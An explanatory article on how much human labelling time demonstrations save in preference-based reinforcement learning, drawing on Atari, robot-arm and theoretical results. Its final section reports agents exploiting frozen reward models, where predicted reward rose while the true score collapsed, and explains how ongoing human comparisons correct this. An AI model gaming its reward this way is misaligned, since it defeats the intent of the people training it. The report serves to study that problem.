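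In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the outputs instead of a person, and the rest of the process can stay the same. Each additional comparison then takes little human time, which removes much of the reason to use demonstrations to reduce the number of comparisons. People still have to decide what the judging model should reward. Collecting more labels also won't average out a systematic error in the model's judgments, because the error affects every label.

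Some tasks do not need even an AI judge. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Chen and colleagues mention work from 2023 that trained a model on its own answers using such right-or-wrong feedback, which reduced the need for human data. This feedback is not limited by the demonstrator's skill, since a program can accept a correct solution that no expert would have found. It does not work for a letter of condolence or a summary for a second-grader, where somebody has to judge which version is better.

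DPO also changes the role of demonstrations. It has no separate reward model to pretrain, and its implicit reward starts at zero for every answer because the policy and the reference model are initially the same. What the model learned from demonstrations is in the reference model, where it affects how far the policy moves but not which answers are preferred in the first comparisons.

The order of the stages has changed less than the source of the data. In 2025, Brown and colleagues still wrote that language models often learn from demonstrations by behavioural cloning before any training on preferences. They also see a "broad lack of principled use" of other kinds of feedback in this field. For instance, a user who rewrites a bad answer provides both a demonstration and a comparison with the original, but the standard sequence would use these in separate stages.

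## How much human time demonstrations save

A demonstration saves human time if it takes less time than the queries it makes unnecessary. Write $T_D$ for the time that people spend on demonstrations, $\Delta N$ for the number of queries they no longer have to answer to get an equally good agent, and $t_q$ for the time per query, including any wait for it to appear. Demonstrations pay if

$$T_D < \Delta N \cdot t_q.$$

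Ibarz and colleagues count 750 labels (answered queries) per hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, a one-minute demonstration has to remove at least 13 queries to save time. The number of queries saved, $\Delta N$, is harder to find because an experimenter has to train agents with and without demonstrations on several numbers of queries, then find the numbers at which both perform equally well.

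### Nine Atari games converted into hours

The Atari experiments come closest to this design, with four label schedules for each game. Demonstrations ran at 15 steps per second, so dividing the number of steps by 15 gives the recording time in seconds. The times below are calculated from the paper's rates rather than measured.

| Game | Demonstrated steps | Recording time | Labels that take as long |
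|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 38,665 | 43 min | 537 |
| Breakout | 10,475 | 12 min | 145 |
| Enduro | 42,058 | 47 min | 584 |
| Hero | 32,907 | 37 min | 457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 17,949 | 20 min | 249 |
| Pong | 17,719 | 20 min | 246 |
| Private Eye | 10,899 | 12 min | 151 |
| Q\*bert | 75,472 | 84 min | 1,048 |
| Seaquest | 57,453 | 64 min | 798 |

The full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about 9.1 hours, and demonstrations take little time by comparison. Even in Q\*bert, where demonstrations took longest, they save time overall if they remove the need for about 15% of the labels.

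Demonstrations seem to have saved about two thirds of the human time in Q\*bert. An agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations took 1.4 hours and the 1,133 labels took 1.5, for a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for the 6,800 labels.

But 6,800 labels is a poor baseline in this game. Without demonstrations, the agent scored 5,800 points with 6,800 labels and 7,800 points with 3,400, so doubling the labelling time didn't raise the score. The fair comparison is with the schedule that reaches the same score with the fewest labels. If the agent with demonstrations also beat 7,800 points, it saved 1.6 of 4.5 hours, or about a third. The same happened in Beamrider, where the agent scored 3,000 points with the full schedule and 4,000 with half of it. Any estimate of $\Delta N$ is rough, because each condition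 had three runs and scores don't rise steadily with the number of labels.

### The claim that demonstrations halve human time

Ibarz and colleagues write that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They support this with graphs of performance against hours, where each game's scores are rescaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result from any setup. With 3,400 labels plus demonstrations and automatic labels, even the lowest game's score was higher than the median game's score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations took 37 minutes for the average game, so the comparison is between about 5.2 and 9.1 hours of human time, a saving of 43%.

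The time saved varies widely between games, however. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress with any amount of comparison time in the range tested. In Pong, a synthetic annotator needed very few labels to teach the game with or without demonstrations, so the 20 minutes spent recording them saved no time. In Enduro, 47 minutes of demonstrations made the agent worse. A project that doesn't know in advance which kind of task it has can't count on halving its human time.

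Using 20% of the demonstrations already improved performance significantly, so people can also record fewer. In Q\*bert, 20% is 17 minutes of play, so fairly little time is lost if the demonstrations don't help. Recording fewer doesn't reduce the total human time much, though, because labeling takes most of the hours.

Demonstrations can also make it worthwhile to spend more time on labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert, extra labels kept improving agents that had demonstrations. Someone who wants the best possible agent for these games would therefore record demonstrations and then provide as many labels as they have time for, which would improve the agent but not save time.

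### Costs outside the count

Ibarz and colleagues calculated most of these hours from synthetic labels rather than from time people spent labeling. They didn't run the agent with human annotators but without demonstrations, so their experiments don't measure how much time demonstrations save when people do the labeling.

The count also weights an hour of expert play and an hour of labelling equally. If an expert's hour costs $w$ times as much as an annotator's, the rule becomes $w\,T_D < \Delta N \cdot t_q$. In Q\*bert, 1.4 hours of demonstrations replaced 7.6 hours of labels compared with the full schedule, so demonstrations save money if an expert's hour costs less than 5.4 times as much as an annotator's. Compared with the 3,400-label schedule, the limit is about 2.2 times.

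This count leaves out time spent learning the task, because the demonstrator was already an expert game tester. In Q\*bert, more than about six hours of practice would cancel out even the larger estimate of the time saved. The annotators, by contrast, only had to recognise good play. However, demonstrations can be used in more than one project. Ibarz and colleagues reused a set that Hester and colleagues had already used, so they didn't have to record it again.

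Annotators also have to be available at the right times. A full run needs around 42 labelling sessions over more than ten days, with one every 12 rounds, or about every six hours. After the first 500 labels, an average session has about 150 labels and takes 12 minutes. Nine hours of work would be easier to arrange in one sitting, and an expert can record all the demonstrations that way.

### When each question takes 45 seconds to appear

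The time per query matters as much as the number of queries. In the DemPref user study, people spent about 30 minutes training the robot arm, according to Palan and colleagues. Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 queries required about 11 minutes of waiting.

Demonstrations save more time when people have to wait longer for each comparison. In simulation, one demonstration replaced 10 comparisons for this arm. The waits for 10 comparisons alone add up to 7.5 minutes, so a five-minute demonstration would save time. At the Atari rate, 10 comparisons would take only 48 seconds, so the demonstration would take several times longer than the comparisons it replaced.

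Generating queries faster also saves time, which reduces how much time demonstrations can save. Palan and colleagues were working on ways to spread the computation over several machines, and Bıyık and colleagues later chose most of their queries from 500,000 pairs they had generated in advance.

If an agent learns only from stored data, people can answer all the questions in one session without waiting. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this case on eight simulated robot tasks. The table shows average success rates across the tasks. SPW uses one demonstration, and the other methods use none.

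| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 45% | 42% |
| LiRE, which builds ranked lists from preferences | 54% | 56% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

SPW did better with 100 labels than either of the other methods did with 200. So the demonstration replaced at least 100 labels, which would take a person 8 minutes at the Atari rate. It probably replaced many more, because the methods without a demonstration hardly improved when given twice as many labels. But a trained policy supplied the demonstration, and a person steering a robot arm might produce a less useful one.

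### What theory can guarantee

Experiments on particular tasks can't show in general how savings grow with the number of demonstrations. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) prove a bound for agents that first imitate an expert and then learn from comparisons. They describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of this combination.

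Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works like this:

1. It trains a policy on $n$ demonstrations by behavioural cloning, and estimates from the same data how the environment responds to actions.
2. It draws a ball around the cloned policy, which contains all policies that produce similar trajectories. The measure of similarity is the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The ball is large enough to contain the expert's policy with high probability, and its radius shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
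3. It repeatedly picks two policies from the ball, generates a trajectory from each, and asks which is better. It prefers pairs about which it is most uncertain, and drops policies that the answers rule out.

The bound concerns regret. In each round, the regret is how far the average score of the two chosen policies falls short of the best policy's score. Added up over $T$ rounds, it satisfies

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\Big(1 + \frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

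with high probability. Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert reaches any state and action that the expert ever visits at a given step. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. More demonstrations lower both terms, and for a fixed $T$ the bound approaches zero as $n$ grows.

This bound is on regret, not on the number of queries, but an example shows how the two are related. Suppose $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.01, and ignore the factors that $\tilde{O}$ hides. With 10 demonstrations, the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.168 after 1,000 comparisons. With 100 demonstrations, it falls to the same value after about 130. The 90 extra demonstrations therefore replace about 870 comparisons, which would take 70 minutes at the Atari rate, so they save time overall if each takes less than 46 seconds. Real savings could be quite different, since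 the actual regret may be far below the bound in either case.

The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, as in DemPref, and people must answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The expert's policy must be among those the algorithm considers, and $\gamma_{\min}$ must be above zero.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the expert's policy is also the best policy. The regret can vanish because, with unlimited demonstrations, behavioural cloning would reproduce that policy exactly and comparisons would add nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a mediocre demonstrator like the one in Enduro.

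The constants are large as well. One test environment has five states, four actions and episodes of eight steps, and the experiment in it used two demonstrations. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius below 1 only with more than 100,000 demonstrations. Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so a ball with a larger radius contains every policy.

### BRIDGE in practice

Macuglia and colleagues used much smaller balls in their experiments than the theorem requires, so they tested the idea behind BRIDGE rather than its guarantee. They tried four simulated tasks: the five-state environment, a small grid, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged robot. They used the true reward to decide every comparison. BRIDGE had lower total regret on all four tasks than either behavioural cloning or preference learning alone.

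The tests were easier than ordinary reinforcement learning because BRIDGE chose from a list of ready-made policies. For the arm and the four-legged robot, the researchers made this list by adding small or large amounts of noise to the cloned policy. The version without demonstrations searched the same list, so it benefited indirectly from the demonstrations and might have done much worse from scratch. Each round on these two tasks also used 10 comparisons of the same pair of policies, so 200 rounds would take a human annotator about 2.7 hours.

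The most useful result for planning is about demonstration quality. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained in the ball on the grid task, depending on how often a random action replaced the expert's.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
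| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Ten demonstrations ruled out almost nothing even when they were perfect. With 10% random actions, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 made no real difference, and with 20% random actions, no number of demonstrations helped much. A demonstrator who makes frequent mistakes can't compensate by recording more demonstrations, so the time would be better spent on comparisons.

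### Saving queries without an expert

Demonstrations have competitors, and some of them need no expert. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, start from the same problem as Ibarz and colleagues, that clips of a random policy teach the reward model little. They consider demonstrations too difficult to obtain, so their agent explores by itself before the first query. It earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

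$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar state the agent has visited. The further away that state is, the higher the reward. The agent learns to move in many different ways, and a person then has varied clips to compare. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old data.

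On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method used 2,100 and still didn't match an agent trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. PEBBLE and the updated method used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so exploration explains only part of the difference. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards helped significantly, and exploring first helped further.

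The researchers also answered queries themselves, using 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the same behaviour. The comparison is informal, and people who designed the method may give better answers than contractors. Still, it suggests a large saving on a task that nobody could easily demonstrate.

Robot arm tasks are harder to learn. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, which would take a person 33 hours at the Atari rate. They reduce the number by pretraining the reward model on data from other tasks. For example, data from teaching a robot to open windows and drawers should help it learn to open doors.

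Their method looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which a little training is enough to learn any of the earlier tasks:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

$L_i$ is the usual loss on comparisons from task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step on task $i$, so the method chooses starting weights by how well the model does after adapting. On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights after every batch of answers and adapts again to all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well.

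After pretraining on 10 tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons. For the drawer task, that would be 1,250 comparisons, or 1.7 hours. On three of the tasks, the method did nearly as well with a fortieth.

The earlier tasks took no human time here because their known rewards supplied the labels. If people had to label them, the project would need enough new tasks for the time saved to make up for the time spent labelling. Hejna and Sadigh point out that demonstrations could reduce this labelling. If a robot already has a policy for each earlier task, a program can label clips of that task's policy as better than clips of the others. Demonstrations of earlier tasks would then reduce the number of queries needed for new tasks.

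They also had real people train agents with around a hundred answers or fewer. People could teach a robot arm to close a window with the pretrained reward model, but not with PEBBLE. Pretraining had a drawback when the task was closing a door. A robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, which PEBBLE partly learned, but the pretrained model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

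Many queries were also too difficult. The program chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and people often couldn't tell the clips apart. The researchers added a skip button and chose more pairs at random. Guesses do more harm when a method asks fewer questions, because it depends more on each answer.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, also train an agent on related tasks first, but they use comparisons to adapt the policy to a new task instead of fine-tuning a reward model. Their program chooses the sequence of questions to gain as much information as possible while tolerating wrong answers.

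### When a machine answers the questions

Using AI annotators, as in language model training, changes the calculation most because it brings the human time per query, $t_q$, close to zero. Demonstrations then can't save much human time by removing queries.

Demonstrations can still be useful when preference labels take no human time. In the Atari experiments, a synthetic annotator labeled preferences using the true score, but agents trained without demonstrations still didn't learn to play Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

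AI judges also make mistakes, and on a real robot, rewards from RoboReward led to worse policies than rewards from people. A project could use an AI judge for most comparisons and have people answer the ones it tends to get wrong. The break-even rule would then apply only to the comparisons that people answer.

### Why some questions have to come late

All of these methods reduce the number of questions. Ibarz and colleagues tested asking none while the agent learned. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full label schedule and automatic labels, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on its scores.

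The new agents didn't do significantly better in any game, although their reward model was fully trained from the start, which should have given them an advantage. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the agents found behaviour that the model scored far too highly, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

The original agents had learned from the same kind of reward model without this lasting damage. When an agent exploits an error during normal training, the behaviour soon appears in the clips, the annotator ranks those clips lower, and the next update corrects the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw performance drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

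The frozen reward models had already learned from 6,800 labels, equivalent to nine hours of work. The problem was the coverage of the feedback rather than the amount. The labels covered only one agent's behaviour, so a new agent could find errors in situations the old one had never reached. More demonstrations would be unlikely to fix this, because an expert doesn't show how an agent will exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

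These three games are also among the four in which demonstrations helped most, so a project that saves many hours by recording demonstrations will probably need some live queries too. Near the end of the full schedule, the annotator compares about five pairs per round, which takes only 24 seconds for every 100,000 steps of play.

How quickly an annotator notices a problem in such a small sample depends on how common the problem is. Five pairs contain ten random clips. If the agent spends half its time exploiting an error, at least one clip will almost certainly show it. If it spends 1% of its time doing so, the chance is about 10% per round, so the annotator will see an example roughly every ten rounds. That is fast enough for a game, where a few bad rounds only waste computing time, but a physical robot could do a lot of damage before anyone saw the first clip.
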